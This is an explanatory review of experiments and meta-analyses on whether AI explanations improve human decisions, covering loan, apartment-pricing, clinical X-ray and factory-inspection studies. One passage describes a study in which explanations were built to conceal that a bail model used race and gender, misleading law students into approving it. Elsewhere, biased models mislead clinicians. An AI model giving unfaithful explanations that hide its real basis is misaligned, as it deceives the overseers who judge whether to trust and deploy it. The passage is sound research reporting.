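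In the bank's imagined trial, officers with the recommendation and the chart were right on 78.6% of files. Suppose the officers' individual scores have a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. Leaving out the small correction, g for the officers with the chart depends on what one compares them with:

- Officers alone: (78.6 − 70) / 10 = 0.86
- Software alone: (78.6 − 80) / 10 = −0.14
- Officers with the recommendation only: (78.6 − 76) / 10 = 0.26

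The same performance is much better than one baseline and slightly worse than another. Only the 0.26 figure measures the effect of the chart.

### People with AI, compared with either alone

Vaccaro and colleagues screened 5,126 papers for experiments that reported how well people did alone, the AI did alone and the two did together. They found 106 such experiments in 74 papers published between January 2020 and June 2023. Many experiments had several conditions or measures, which gave 370 effect sizes in all.

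People with AI did better on average than people alone (g = 0.64, 95% confidence interval 0.53 to 0.74), so there was augmentation. If scores follow a bell curve, the average person with AI does better than about 74% of people without it. But there was no complementary performance on average, because the combination did worse than the better of the person or the AI alone (g = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07).

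Both results hold because the AI alone was better than the person alone in 249 of the 370 comparisons. In those, people with AI did 0.74 better than people alone but 0.54 worse than the AI alone. Where people alone were better than the AI, the combination beat both by an average of 0.46. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. They also found signs that experiments in which AI helped people were more likely to be published, so the 0.64 may be too high. They found no such signs for the −0.23.

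Participants saw an explanation in 142 of the 370 comparisons. People working with an AI outperformed people working alone by 0.62 with explanations and 0.65 without. They fell short of the person or the AI alone, whichever was better, by 0.25 with explanations and 0.21 without. Neither result differed significantly between comparisons with and without explanations.

Comparing the average results with and without explanations is a limited test of whether explanations help. Many of the results with explanations come from different experiments than those without, and these experiments also differ in their tasks, participants and AI systems. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the explanations could have helped people without any difference between the two averages.

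### How much the results vary

The effects behind the average of −0.23 also vary widely. Vaccaro and colleagues report an I² of 97.7%, which means they attribute almost all the variation between results to real differences between the experiments rather than chance. Even small real differences produce a high I² when the samples are large enough, so the variance of the underlying effects is a better measure of how far apart they are. The paper's supplement reports a variance of 1.19, which is a standard deviation of about 1.1. If the underlying effects follow a bell curve around −0.23, roughly two in five are positive. This fits the raw results for decision tasks scored by accuracy, where people with AI beat both people alone and the AI alone in 140 of 315 comparisons.

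A hospital or bank can therefore learn little about its own system from the average. The type of task and the relative skill of person and AI account for some of the variation, but much remains unexplained. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that the effect of explanations depends on other factors, such as the type of AI, but they had too few studies to check. They suggest that researchers may wish to de-emphasise explanations. But if explanations improve decisions with one type of AI and worsen them with another, an average near zero is a reason to study them more closely.

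### Explanations compared with the AI's answer alone

A better test uses only experiments in which some participants saw the AI's answer and others saw the same answer with an explanation. Schemmer, Hemmer and colleagues (2022) did this in *A Meta-Analysis of the Utility of Explainable Artificial Intelligence in Human-AI Decision-Making*. They found nine suitable papers and counted each experimental condition as a study, for a total of 44.

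Of these, 33 compared people who had AI and explanations with people who had no help, and those with AI and explanations did better, with a g of 0.59. As in the bank's trial, this gain includes the effect of the AI's answer. The other 11 studies compared explanations with the AI's answer alone, and the gain was 0.07, with an interval from −0.15 to 0.30. Two of the 11 tested confidence scores, which Schemmer and colleagues count as explanations although such scores give no reasons.

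The newest meta-analysis, *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026), is larger and more precise. It covers 27 papers on tasks with right and wrong answers. Haag pooled data from 7,706 participants to compare giving people explanations with giving them the AI's answer alone, and found that explanations produced a gain of 0.09, which is just statistically significant.

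| Meta-analysis | Papers | AI with explanations, against no AI | AI with explanations, against AI without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schemmer and colleagues | 9 | 0.59 (0.39 to 0.79) | 0.07 (−0.15 to 0.30) |
| Vaccaro and colleagues | 74 | 0.62 (0.51 to 0.73) | no direct estimate |
| Haag | 27 | 0.52 (0.28 to 0.76) | 0.09 (0.01 to 0.16) |

The three agree closely, but they are not independent confirmations, because some of the same experiments appear in more than one of them.

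With a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, a g of 0.09 is a gain of about 0.9 points. The chart would give the bank about nine more correct decisions per 1,000, compared with the 60 more it got from the recommendation.

Even that may be too high. Haag rated each experiment for risk of bias, such as not making clear how people were assigned to groups or excluding many participants from the analysis. The gain from explanations was 0.28 in experiments with a high risk, 0.11 in those with some concerns, and 0.05 in those with a low risk, which is not significantly different from zero. Without the high-risk experiments, the overall gain falls to 0.07, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.15. Haag still concludes that explanations improve performance modestly. A more cautious reading is that the average benefit is probably below one percentage point and may be zero.

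### Inside the experiments

Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment on predicting income and reoffending, described earlier, is typical of the experiments behind these averages. The explanation was a rule naming a few facts about the person that were enough to determine the AI's prediction, regardless of the others. The AI's predictions were correct about 84% of the time for income and 69% for reoffending.

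According to figures that Schemmer and colleagues collected, participants predicting income were right 64% of the time alone, 70% with the AI's prediction and 73% with the prediction and the rule. The three-point gain from adding the rule was not significant. Participants predicting reoffending averaged 63.7% alone, 63.9% with the prediction and 60.0% with the rule, and Alufaisan and colleagues found no significant differences among these averages.

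Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, so they had many chances to notice when the AI failed. They followed it more often when it was right than when it was wrong, but the rules made no difference to this. Only 14 of the 200 people who had AI help were more accurate than the AI they worked with. Ten of the 14 had seen predictions about reoffending without a rule, and three had seen them with one.

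Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020), in *Effect of Confidence and Explanation on Accuracy and Trust Calibration in AI-Assisted Decision Making*, used an explanation much closer to the loan officer's chart. Their participants also predicted incomes. Some saw attributions, which showed how far each fact had moved the AI's prediction and were calculated with Shapley values, the game-theory result behind SHAP. Others saw the AI's confidence instead. According to Schemmer and colleagues' figures, people were right 70.0% of the time with the AI's answer alone, 69.8% with the confidence score and 65.5% with the attributions. Only nine people saw the attributions, so the drop could easily be chance.

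In both experiments on income, the AI may have been better at the task than the participants. Someone working with a much better AI does best by following it almost every time, and any explanation that encourages this will look useful. Bansal and colleagues (2021) avoided this problem in *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* by choosing tasks on which people and the AI were about equally accurate. To be more accurate than either alone, participants had to judge in each case whether they or the AI was right.

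They judged whether reviews of beers and books were positive, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. Some saw the AI's answer with its confidence. Others saw explanations, which came either from LIME or from human experts, and which covered the AI's preferred answer or its top two. Schemmer and colleagues give these percentages of right answers:

| Task | People alone | With AI and its confidence | With AI and explanations |
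|---|---|---|---|
| Beer reviews | 82.0 | 89.0 | 87.5 to 89.5 |
| Book reviews | 87.5 | 90.5 | 91.0 to 92.0 |
| Logic questions | 58.0 | 69.5 | 68.0 to 70.0 |

People working with the AI did better than people or the AI alone, but those who also saw explanations did no better than those who saw only the AI's confidence score. Explanations made people more likely to accept the AI's answer, whether or not it was right. About 100 people saw each version, far more than in Zhang, Liao and Bellamy's experiment. The result is weak evidence about whether explanations help more than the AI's answer alone, because the comparison group also saw the confidence score.

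Some experiments have found clear gains. In one by Buçinca and colleagues, participants judged from a photograph whether a meal contained more than a certain percentage of fat. According to Schemmer and colleagues, participants were right 46.5% of the time on their own, 68% with the AI's answer and 74% when the answer came with an explanation, either similar meals or a rule. The increase from 68% to 74% was significant. Participants were better at spotting the AI's mistakes when they saw similar meals, although they preferred the rules and trusted them more.

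### One decision in three stages

All these experiments compare different groups of people. Cohen, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making*, instead followed the same people through each decision. Their 27 participants, all master's students in science and technology, solved up to 16 visual puzzles by choosing the picture that completed a pattern of shapes. They received 10 shekels for each right answer.

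Participants first answered alone and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. Finally, they saw an explanation and could change their answer again. In one half of the session, the language model Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the answer and explained it in a few lines of text. In the other half, a specialised image model supplied the answer, and the explanation was a heatmap of the image regions that most affected the model's output.

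| Stage | Right answers | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Alone | 37.0% | 3.66 |
| After the AI's answer | 49.8% | 3.61 |
| After the explanation | 48.8% | 3.81 |

In a study by Cohen and colleagues, seeing the AI's answer raised participants' accuracy by almost 13 percentage points but barely changed their confidence. Seeing the explanation as well significantly raised their confidence but not their accuracy. When the AI was wrong, participants were right 33.7% of the time both before and after they saw the explanation. When the AI was right, their accuracy fell from 64.8% to 62.0%, which was not a significant change.

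The participants could have gained much more. They saw on screen that the AI had been right about 76% of the time, but their final accuracy was far lower. Neither kind of explanation led them to use the AI's right answers more.

No group took a third look at the puzzle without an explanation, so confidence may have risen simply because people had thought about the puzzle for longer. The staged procedure may also understate the effect of explanations, since people who have just reconsidered an answer may be reluctant to change it again.

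Cohen and colleagues ran a second experiment that avoids both problems. They gave 100 students similar puzzles, and each student saw only one version of the AI's help, shown all at once. Students who worked alone were right 24.6% of the time, while the groups with AI were right between 53.5% and 60.5% of the time. Adding a text, a heatmap or the AI's probabilities for each option to the AI's answer made no significant difference. However, each group had only 20 people.

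### Are these fair tests?

Crowd workers have little reason to study an explanation. In Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, they earned four dollars, and the median participant finished 10 practice decisions and 50 real ones in 18 minutes, or about 18 seconds per decision. In that time they had to read a description of the person, the AI's prediction and, in some cases, a rule explaining it. A loan officer with more time and more at stake might benefit more from the same rule.

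Vaccaro and colleagues found no significant difference between crowd workers and other participants. People working with AI fell short of the better of the two working alone by 0.29 among crowd workers and 0.14 among other participants. The shortfall was 0.23 for both experts and non-experts. These figures measure the whole effect of working with AI, so they don't show whether experts use explanations better than crowd workers do. Some experiments with professionals report gains, including *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration* (2024), which tested factory workers and radiologists.

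The tasks are also often artificial, such as guessing strangers' incomes. Vaccaro and colleagues warn that the tasks researchers choose may not represent how organisations use AI. In one more realistic study, people screened real entries to a social impact challenge run through MIT Solve. According to iStart's *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, a trade press article, the AI's recommendations improved their decisions, but adding a written explanation only made them follow the advice more often. One study can't settle the matter, but it shows that the disappointing results are not confined to invented tasks.

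Another objection is that most of the older experiments used simple models. Vaccaro and colleagues did find that the shortfall when people and AI worked together was 0.59 with simple models and almost zero (0.02) with deep learning. But a more accurate AI does not necessarily make explanations more useful, since it makes fewer mistakes for people to catch. Newer methods of explanation have not reliably done better. In *From Text to Trust* (2025), participants predicted incomes and reoffending, as in Alufaisan and colleagues' experiment, and some also saw a language model's written analysis. The analysis did not significantly change their accuracy, overreliance or underreliance, whether they saw it all at once or step by step.

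The objection about small samples is correct for almost any single experiment. With 50 people in each group, an experiment has an 80% chance of detecting an effect only if g is about 0.56 or more. To have the same chance of detecting the 0.09 in Haag's analysis, it would need about 1,900 people in each group. A result of "no significant difference" in one of these experiments therefore rules out a large benefit at most. The meta-analyses solve this problem to a fair extent by pooling experiments. The upper end of Haag's interval is 0.16, so an average benefit of even 0.2 is unlikely for the kinds of task and participant that researchers have studied.

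Researchers who pool studies must again decide which explanations to count together. A heatmap has little in common with a list of similar cases, but Vaccaro and colleagues recorded only whether there was an explanation. Haag compared feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples, and found that the type alone made no significant difference. This doesn't show that the types are interchangeable, because an explanation that suits only some tasks could look mediocre on average. Haag discusses a theory that a display helps when it suits the task.

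### What an average near zero can hide

The clearest example of such a difference is in the paper that described the visual puzzles. Cohen and colleagues gave another 80 students logic questions like those Bansal and colleagues had used. Students who saw only the AI's answer were right 48.5% of the time, compared with 72.5% for those who also saw a language model's explanation. The students with explanations accepted more of the AI's right answers and corrected more of its wrong ones. Each group had only 20 students and there were only ten questions, so the 24-point gain may well be an overestimate. Averaging the results for puzzles and logic questions would have hidden the gain on the logic questions.

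Schemmer and colleagues estimated that the true effect in a new experiment on explanations could plausibly be anywhere between −0.59 and 0.74 standard deviations. If the standard deviation were 10 points, that would mean anything from almost 6 points worse to more than 7 points better. The results in Haag's larger set vary less. When Haag removed five unusual results, I² fell from 50% to 15%, though removing the most extreme results is bound to reduce the variation among the rest.

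Opposite effects can also cancel out within a single experiment. If the bank's software had been right about 68% of the time, the chart would have left the officers' accuracy unchanged, even though they accepted far more wrong recommendations with it. Something similar seems to have happened in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026). Participants who saw explanations followed the AI more often, but much of the increase came from cases where it was wrong, and their overall accuracy barely changed.

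Explanations can also reduce one kind of mistake while increasing the other. In an experiment by Carton and colleagues, summarised by Schemmer and colleagues, people decided whether online comments were toxic while the software highlighted suspicious words. Their accuracy was about the same with and without the highlighting, but with it they tended to miss more toxic comments and condemn fewer harmless ones. That might suit a website that mainly wanted to avoid censoring people, but not one that mainly wanted to protect children. The bank loses more on a bad loan than it gives up by refusing a good one, so a similar shift could be expensive even if the number of right decisions stayed the same.

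An average over a short session can also miss slow effects. *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy* (2025) suggests that explanations may help people learn which features of a case matter and when to rely on their own judgement. An officer might gain nothing from the chart in her first week but a good deal after a year in which she also learned who repaid. She might instead stop reading the files. An 18-minute experiment can't show which of these would happen.

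## Why can explanations make human judgement worse?

An accurate, clearly written explanation can still lead someone to a worse decision. People may take it as a sign that the AI is competent and accept more of its answers, including the wrong ones. It may also draw their attention away from the case they are judging. An inaccurate explanation may teach them something false about the model or the task. And since explanations usually come with the AI's answer, people may interpret the evidence in light of that answer. Researchers have some evidence for each of these accounts, but most of the experiments can also be interpreted in another way.

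### Agreeing more, right or wrong

Participants in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* made more correct decisions with one interface than with another, but caught fewer of the AI's errors with it. The researchers asked 240 people with some experience of buying used cars, none of them professional dealers, whether the asking prices in online listings were reasonable or too high. Each participant judged 16 listings, with photographs and technical details. Three car experts had decided the correct answers beforehand.

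The AI, the language model GPT-5.1, judged each listing once from the photographs, once from the technical details and once from both together. The judgement based on both was its recommendation. One group of participants saw only this recommendation. A second group also saw the other two judgements, a third saw the recommendation with a written explanation, and a fourth saw all three judgements, each with its own explanation.

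The AI was right on 75% of listings. The table splits each group's decisions by whether the advice was right and whether participants accepted it, as percentages of all decisions.

| What participants saw | Accepted right advice | Rejected right advice | Accepted wrong advice | Rejected wrong advice | Right decisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation only | 50.8 | 24.2 | 14.1 | 10.9 | 61.8 |
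| With separate verdicts | 54.1 | 20.9 | 15.9 | 9.1 | 63.1 |
| With an explanation | 53.9 | 21.1 | 15.0 | 10.0 | 63.9 |
| With both | 58.0 | 17.0 | 16.1 | 8.9 | 66.9 |

Between the top row and the bottom row, participants gained 7.2 points by accepting more right advice and lost 2.0 by accepting more wrong advice, for a net gain of about 5 points. The share of right recommendations they accepted rose by 9.6 points and the share of wrong ones by 8.4, so they became more likely to accept advice whether it was right or wrong.

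If people reacted the same way to an AI that was right less than about 47% of the time, their accuracy would fall. Few organisations would knowingly use such an AI, but one that does well on average can be that inaccurate on unfamiliar kinds of cases.

Results for the separate verdicts suggest why people agreed with the AI more. The listings were chosen so that the two verdicts agreed on half of them and conflicted on the other half, with the AI right 75% of the time in each half. Agreement between the verdicts was therefore no sign that the recommendation was right. But when the verdicts agreed, showing them raised the acceptance of right advice from 70.8% to 80.0% and cut the rejection of wrong advice from 37.5% to 25.0%. When they conflicted, showing them changed almost nothing. Participants seem to have found agreement reassuring without finding conflict alarming, even though both verdicts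 came from the same model and could share its mistakes.

This behaviour may have been more sensible than it looks. Outside the experiment, agreement between two assessments is often a sign of accuracy, and participants got no feedback that could have taught them otherwise. People who are right 62% of the time also have good reason to rely more on an AI that is right 75% of the time. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* does not establish whether participants were following a majority or believed they had independent confirmation.

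The evidence that people became worse at catching errors is also weaker than the evidence that they did not become better. The differences between the four groups in how people handled wrong advice were not statistically significant. Only eight of the 64 listings combined agreeing verdicts with a wrong recommendation, so the fall from 37.5% to 25.0% may be partly due to those particular cars.

The written explanations contained real arguments about the cars, so their content may have persuaded people. Testing the effect of an explanation's mere presence requires one that contains no real argument, such as "We recommend refusing this loan because our software has assessed the application" (an invented example). Eiband and colleagues (2019) studied such placebo explanations in *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* cites that study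 as evidence that they can raise trust. This supports the idea that people treat having a reason as a sign of competence, but it doesn't show that the added trust made anyone's decisions worse.

### Studying the model and missing the case

In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) showed people the model itself, which is even more open than giving them an explanation. Across four experiments, 3,800 crowd workers estimated the prices of apartments on the Upper West Side of New York with a model's help. The simplest version of the model added $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracted $260,000.

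This worked well for ordinary apartments, but the model added $350,000 for a bathroom whether or not there was a bedroom to go with it. Two one-bedroom apartments from the experiment, both of 750 square feet, show the problem:

- One bathroom: 350,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 = $840,000. It sold for $849,000.
- Two bathrooms: 700,000 + 750,000 − 260,000 = $1,190,000. It sold for $649,000.

In the first experiment, some participants saw the model's formula and others saw only its predictions. The model used either two facts or eight, which made four groups, and a fifth group had no model. Participants practised on ten apartments with their real prices, then went through twelve new ones. For each, they guessed what the model would predict, saw its prediction and gave their own estimate of the price. The last two apartments were unusual. One had two bathrooms, as above, and the other was an invented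 one-bedroom apartment with three bathrooms in 726 square feet, which the model priced at about $1.5 million.

People who saw the two-fact formula were much better at guessing the model's predictions, by nearly 0.9 standard deviations according to the published test statistics. They did not follow the model more closely on ordinary apartments, although most people would have done better to copy its predictions than to adjust them. On the apartment with three bathrooms, people who could see a formula stayed closer to the model's inflated price than people who couldn't. The difference was small, roughly $37,000 or 0.2 standard deviations, but it was in the opposite direction from the usual hope that seeing how a model works helps people catch its mistakes.

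The later experiments changed the set-up to find out why. The sizes in the table are approximate and also come from the test statistics.

| Experiment | Participants | What changed | Did seeing the formula make people correct the model less? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,250 | | Yes, by 0.2 standard deviations |
| 2 | 750 | Prices cut to a tenth | Yes, by 0.3 |
| 3 | 999 | People estimated every price before seeing the model | No difference found |
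| 4, no warning | 397 | No guessing of the model's predictions | Yes, by 0.35 to 0.4 |
| 4, with warning | 403 | A message pointed out the unusual layout | No significant difference |

Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues attribute this to information overload. People who are busy with the formula don't notice that three bathrooms is a strange number for one bedroom. In the third experiment, participants had already looked at the apartment without the formula on the screen, and in the fourth, the message pointed out the oddity. The groups that saw the eight-fact formula, who had the most to read, were also the worst at guessing the model's predictions and at estimating ordinary prices, though the researchers looked for this pattern only after seeing the results.

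"Overload" may be too strong a word. The fourth experiment used only the two-fact model, so the people whose judgement suffered had just two numbers and a subtraction to work through. "Distraction" seems more accurate, but no one measured where participants looked or how burdened they felt.

Persuasion could produce the same results. Someone who sees that the formula adds $350,000 for each bathroom may think the high price makes sense, whereas someone who sees only the $1.5 million price has to ask where it came from. The warning would also help if persuasion were the cause, because telling people to consider the unusual layout hinted that the price needed correcting. The evidence from the warning is also mixed. In the fourth experiment, it clearly removed the disadvantage of seeing the formula for one of the two odd apartments. For the other, a non-significant difference remained, and the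 reduction could be due to chance.

The loan officer's chart could distract her in a similar way. If she spends her three minutes working out how 12, 6 and −5 lead from 20% to 33%, she has less time to read the rest of the applicant's file. She could understand the chart perfectly and still miss a crucial letter confirming that he repaid a debt.

### Explanations that mislead

An unfaithful explanation can also do harm by misleading people about how the model works. In *How do I fool you?*, Lakkaraju and Bastani (2019) tested this with 41 law students and a model that predicted whether defendants released on bail would flee or commit another crime. The model used race and gender, which the students had earlier said such a model should most clearly ignore. Some students saw the model's actual rules. Others saw one of three explanations, each matching the model's predictions in at least 97%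 of test cases. Each student then said whether they would trust the model enough to deploy it.

Only 9.1% of the students who saw the actual rules said yes, as did 10% of those whose explanation mentioned race and gender. When the explanation left out race and gender, 70% said yes, and 88% did when it also mentioned facts that the students thought relevant, such as earlier time in jail.

An explanation can match a model's predictions and still name facts the model didn't use, because facts about people are correlated. Suppose nearly everyone in one postcode owes a lot and hardly anyone elsewhere does. A model that refuses applicants from that postcode will give almost the same answers as a rule that refuses heavy debtors. If the bank tests an explanation only by comparing its answers with the model's, "the model refuses heavy debtors" will pass, even though the model uses postcode. The value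 of NIST's advice to test the fidelity of explanations therefore depends on which test the bank chooses.

The students were deciding whether a model was acceptable, not judging defendants. The model was right in about 83% of test cases, and a judge who trusted it might have predicted more accurately than one who refused to use it. The misleading explanations made the students less able to reject a model they would have found objectionable. About ten students saw each version, so one student changing their mind would have moved a percentage by about ten points. Lakkaraju and Bastani also designed their explanations to mislead, so the experiment can't show how often ordinary explanation methods mislead people by accident.

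An explanation can also mislead people when the AI's answer is correct. Spitzer and colleagues (2025) studied this case in *Don't Be Fooled* and found that people picked up flawed reasoning from the incorrect explanations and did worse at the task afterwards, when the AI no longer helped them.

Counting the right decisions people make with the AI could miss this harm. Suppose the software rightly recommends refusing a series of applicants because of their debts, but a faulty explanation blames their new jobs each time. An officer who follows the advice makes the right decisions but comes to believe that a new job is a reason to refuse someone. When the software is down, she turns away a nurse with no debts who changed hospitals last month. An experienced officer may be better protected than a trainee, because she has her own idea of who repays and can notice when the explanations don't fit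 it.

### Seeing the answer first

Anchoring is the tendency of people's judgements to stay close to a number or answer they saw early on. In the loan example, an officer who has just read "33%" may take a recent change of job as another sign of trouble. If she had opened the file first, she might have seen that the change was a promotion.

The apartment experiments provide some evidence of such a pull. When the model overpriced the apartment with two bathrooms by more than half a million dollars, people who saw its prediction came closer to the true price than the model did, but were further off than people who had no model. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that the model's price acted as an anchor. But ordinary advice-taking would produce the same result. The model was usually more accurate than the participants, so they had good reason to move their estimates towards its price,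 even though it was badly wrong in this case. A stricter test would use a number that people have no reason to believe, or show the same AI answer to one group before the evidence and to another group after it.

The third experiment, in which people estimated the prices before they saw the model, doesn't settle the question. Participants had their own first estimate in front of them when they gave their final one, so it may have replaced the model's price as the anchor. They had also examined each apartment undisturbed, which should help if distraction was the problem. And they had three practice apartments instead of ten.

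People can anchor on an AI's answer without seeing any explanation, so explanations do harm through anchoring only if they strengthen it. They may have done so in the first two experiments, where participants gave their own estimate while looking at their earlier guess of what the model would predict. The two-fact formula made those guesses more accurate, and when the model overpriced an apartment, a more accurate guess was higher and therefore a worse anchor. This can't fully account for the harm, because people who saw the formula still corrected the model less in the fourth experiment, which dropped the guessing step.

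In a trial run for their third experiment, Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues asked participants to estimate each apartment's price just before seeing the model's prediction for it. Participants who had seen the two-fact formula on previous apartments gave first estimates that were already closer to the model's prediction. They had probably learned to price bathrooms and floor space as the model did. The researchers changed the design because they needed first estimates that the model had not influenced.

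A bank might run into the same difficulty. After a few hundred charts in which debt is the longest bar, the officer may look for debt first in every file, even before the software's estimate appears. Her judgement will improve if the model weighs debt well. But if the bank asks for her opinion first as a check on the software, that opinion will be less independent than the bank thinks.

*Raising the Stakes* (Johnson, 2026) tested whether people resist an AI's influence more when more depends on the decision. In the experiment, 52 people diagnosed a made-up bone disease in computer-generated creatures, first alone and then with an AI that was right on 28 of 40 cases. Johnson told one group that the disease was life-threatening and that they could earn a larger bonus, which they would start to lose if their accuracy fell below 90%. With the AI's help, this group took longer over each case than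 the lower-stakes group but made more mistakes on the cases where the AI was wrong. The experiment included no explanations, and it is unclear how much higher the stakes felt, because both groups rated the task as about equally important. Still, the result gives some reason to doubt that telling officers to try harder would be enough to counter the AI's influence.

### How strong is the evidence for each account?

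The best-supported finding is that explanations often make people accept more of the AI's answers, including wrong ones. The used-car experiment found this, and so did Bansal and colleagues, using reviews and law school admission questions. The reason is less certain. People may treat an explanation as a sign that the AI is competent, as the placebo study suggests, but the used-car experiment did not separate this from persuasion by good arguments.

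There is solid but narrow evidence that making a model transparent can make its mistakes harder for people to notice. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues found this effect in three large preregistered experiments. The same team ran all three, using one task, a handful of unusual apartments and members of the public, so the effect may not hold for estate agents or loan officers. The researchers' best guess at the cause is information overload.

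The evidence on misleading explanations is much more limited. One small experiment measured people's willingness to deploy a model, and one study found that correct advice caused lasting harm when it came with incorrect explanations. The second finding matters most for trainees, and other teams should try to replicate it.

Psychologists have long studied anchoring, and it probably applies to AI answers too. But the claim that anchoring is why *explanations* do harm rests only on the apartment experiments, where the researchers proposed it to account for results they had not expected.

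## Do explanations help doctors and other professionals?

Crowd workers who guess strangers' incomes may get little from explanations because they know little about the task. A doctor should benefit more, because if an explanation shows that an AI based a pneumonia diagnosis on the patient's shoulder, she knows it used the wrong part of the image. Vaccaro and colleagues found that experts and non-experts working with AI fell equally short, but that comparison didn't isolate the effect of explanations. Experiments that gave explanations to professionals have had mixed results. Some professionals became more accurate, often because they accepted more of the AI's correct answers. The clearest case of people catching more of the AI's mistakes comes from a factory.

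### Heatmaps that pointed to the wrong place

In a 2023 experiment published in the medical journal *JAMA*, Jabbour and colleagues tested whether explanations protect clinicians from a bad model. They recruited 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. Each read vignettes (short case descriptions) about patients hospitalised with acute respiratory failure, including symptoms, laboratory results and a chest X-ray. For each patient, the clinician judged separately whether pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease were causes.

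According to The Hospitalist, the first two vignettes had no AI predictions, to measure how accurate clinicians were on their own. The next six included AI predictions, three from a standard model and three from a model with a systematic bias. The last included advice from a hypothetical colleague. The researchers randomly assigned 226 clinicians to also see which regions of the X-ray had influenced the model, and 231 to see only its predictions.

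The accuracies with AI in this table are the baseline plus the reported change.

| What clinicians saw | Accuracy | Change from baseline, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 73.0% | |
| Standard model | 75.9% | +2.9 (0.5 to 5.2) |
| Standard model with explanations | 77.4% | +4.4 (2.0 to 6.9) |
| Biased model | 61.7% | −11.3 (−15.5 to −7.2) |
| Biased model with explanations | 63.9% | −9.1 (−13.2 to −4.9) |

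Explanations recovered only about 2.3 of the 11.3 points that clinicians lost with the biased model, with an interval from −2.7 to 7.2. Even a recovery of 7.2 points would have left clinicians about four points worse off than with no AI. With the standard model, explanations added 1.5 points, but the intervals for the gains with and without explanations overlap so much that the difference could be due to chance.

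The model raised clinicians' accuracy by 2.9 percentage points when it worked normally and lowered it by 11.3 points when it was biased. These figures suggest that a hospital would do better without the model if it failed in this way for more than about one patient in five.

Most of the loss was in specificity, meaning that clinicians diagnosed more conditions that the patients didn't have. Jabbour told The Hospitalist that her team had meant the faulty explanations to be obvious. The biased model highlighted parts of the X-ray that had nothing to do with the disease, and the researchers expected clinicians to notice this and stop relying on the model.

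In the University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations*, Jabbour says the clinician has to understand both the explanation and what it communicates. This is hard because a doctor has to know that the colours show which parts of the image influenced the prediction, not where the disease is. She then has to conclude that a prediction based on the wrong area is probably wrong for this patient. If she dismisses the colours there as noise, or never looks at them, she will follow the prediction anyway.

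There is some evidence that doctors pay no more attention to an AI's explanations when its advice is unsafe. It comes from *Eye tracking insights into physician behaviour with safe and unsafe explainable AI* (2024), in which physicians assessed six simulated intensive-care patients with sepsis. They examined a mannequin and the patient's data, and an experimenter playing the nurse asked them for a prescription. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026) report the result in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, a review of 51 studies with clinicians.

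These findings are a problem for any rule that relies on professionals to review the basis of a recommendation, as the FDA's test for exempt software does, because the clinicians in Jabbour and colleagues' study could already see that basis on their screens.

### Factory workers and radiologists

Senoner and colleagues got a much better result in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human-AI collaboration*. At a Siemens factory in Switzerland, 48 workers each inspected images of 200 circuit boards, with a picture of a faultless board for comparison. They all saw an AI's score from 0 (almost certainly defective) to 100 (almost certainly faultless). One of two randomly assigned groups also saw a heatmap of where the defect might be. In a second experiment, 113 American radiologists looked for lung lesions in 50 chest X-rays, with either an AI's score alone or a score and a heatmap.

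The main measure was balanced accuracy, the average of the share of defective items people caught and the share of sound items they passed. A worker who approved every board would score 50%, even though most boards were fine.

| | Workers, score only | Workers, score and heatmap | Radiologists, score only | Radiologists, score and heatmap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Balanced accuracy | 88.6% | 96.3% | 79.1% | 83.8% |
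| Defects or lesions found | 82.0% | 93.0% | 90.4% | 90.4% |
| Right AI outputs accepted | 93.5% | 98.6% | 72.4% | 82.1% |
| Wrong AI outputs overruled | 86.4% | 96.9% | 57.7% | 50.8% |

The heatmaps raised balanced accuracy by 7.7 percentage points among factory workers and 4.7 among radiologists. Both gains were statistically significant, and neither group took longer to decide. The AI alone scored 95.6% on the circuit boards, and 73.1% of the workers with heatmaps scored higher.

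Heatmaps helped the factory workers accept the AI's correct predictions and reject its wrong ones, as explanations should. The radiologists accepted more correct predictions with heatmaps, but also more wrong ones. They found no more lesions, and improved only at clearing X-rays without lesions. The published figures imply that they correctly cleared about 77% of these, up from about 68%. That would spare patients some needless scans, but it isn't evidence that the radiologists got better at spotting the AI's errors. Senoner and colleagues write that experts with explanations were more likely to overrule wrong predictions, but this was true only of the factory workers.

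The results on wrong outputs depend heavily on the content of just ten images, because the AI's scores imply that it was wrong on only five of the 200 boards and five of the 50 X-rays. The experiments also had no group without AI, so they can't show whether the AI itself helped.

### Why the results differ

A missing component is easy to see once someone points to it. The heatmap showed the worker where to look, and she could compare that spot with the picture of the faultless board without knowing how the AI had computed its score. A coloured patch on a lung scan is less help to a doctor who has to decide whether a shadow is pneumonia or fluid from a failing heart, especially when the diagnosis also depends on blood tests.

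The factory heatmaps may therefore have helped mainly by showing people where to look. They marked where a board deviated from a faultless one, and an arrow drawn by a colleague might have helped as much. If so, the gain came from making the AI's answer easier to check, and we can learn little from it about the value of knowing the AI's reasons.

The AI was also far more reliable in the factory. It classified 97.5% of the boards and 90% of the X-rays correctly, whereas a biased model supplied half of the AI predictions in Jabbour and colleagues' study. Senoner and colleagues mention an earlier study in which explanations improved accuracy by only 1.5 points, and suggest that its biased explanations may have made participants trust the AI less. That may be right, but a hospital mostly wants to know how heatmaps affect decisions when a model fails systematically, and an experiment with an accurate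 model can't show that.

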